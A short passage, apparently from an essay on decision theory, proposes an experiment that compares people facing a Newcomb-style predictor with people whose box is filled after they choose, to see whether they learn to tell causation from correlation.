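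A direct test would have people play many rounds against a predictor and record their choices and what they found in the box. A second group would play against someone who fills the box after they announce their choice, with the same match rate between choices and boxes. The groups would then differ only in when the box was filled, as the two Göttingen groups differed only in the story about pixin. If the first group learned to take two boxes and the second learned to take one, people would be distinguishing what their own choices cause from what those choices only correlate with.
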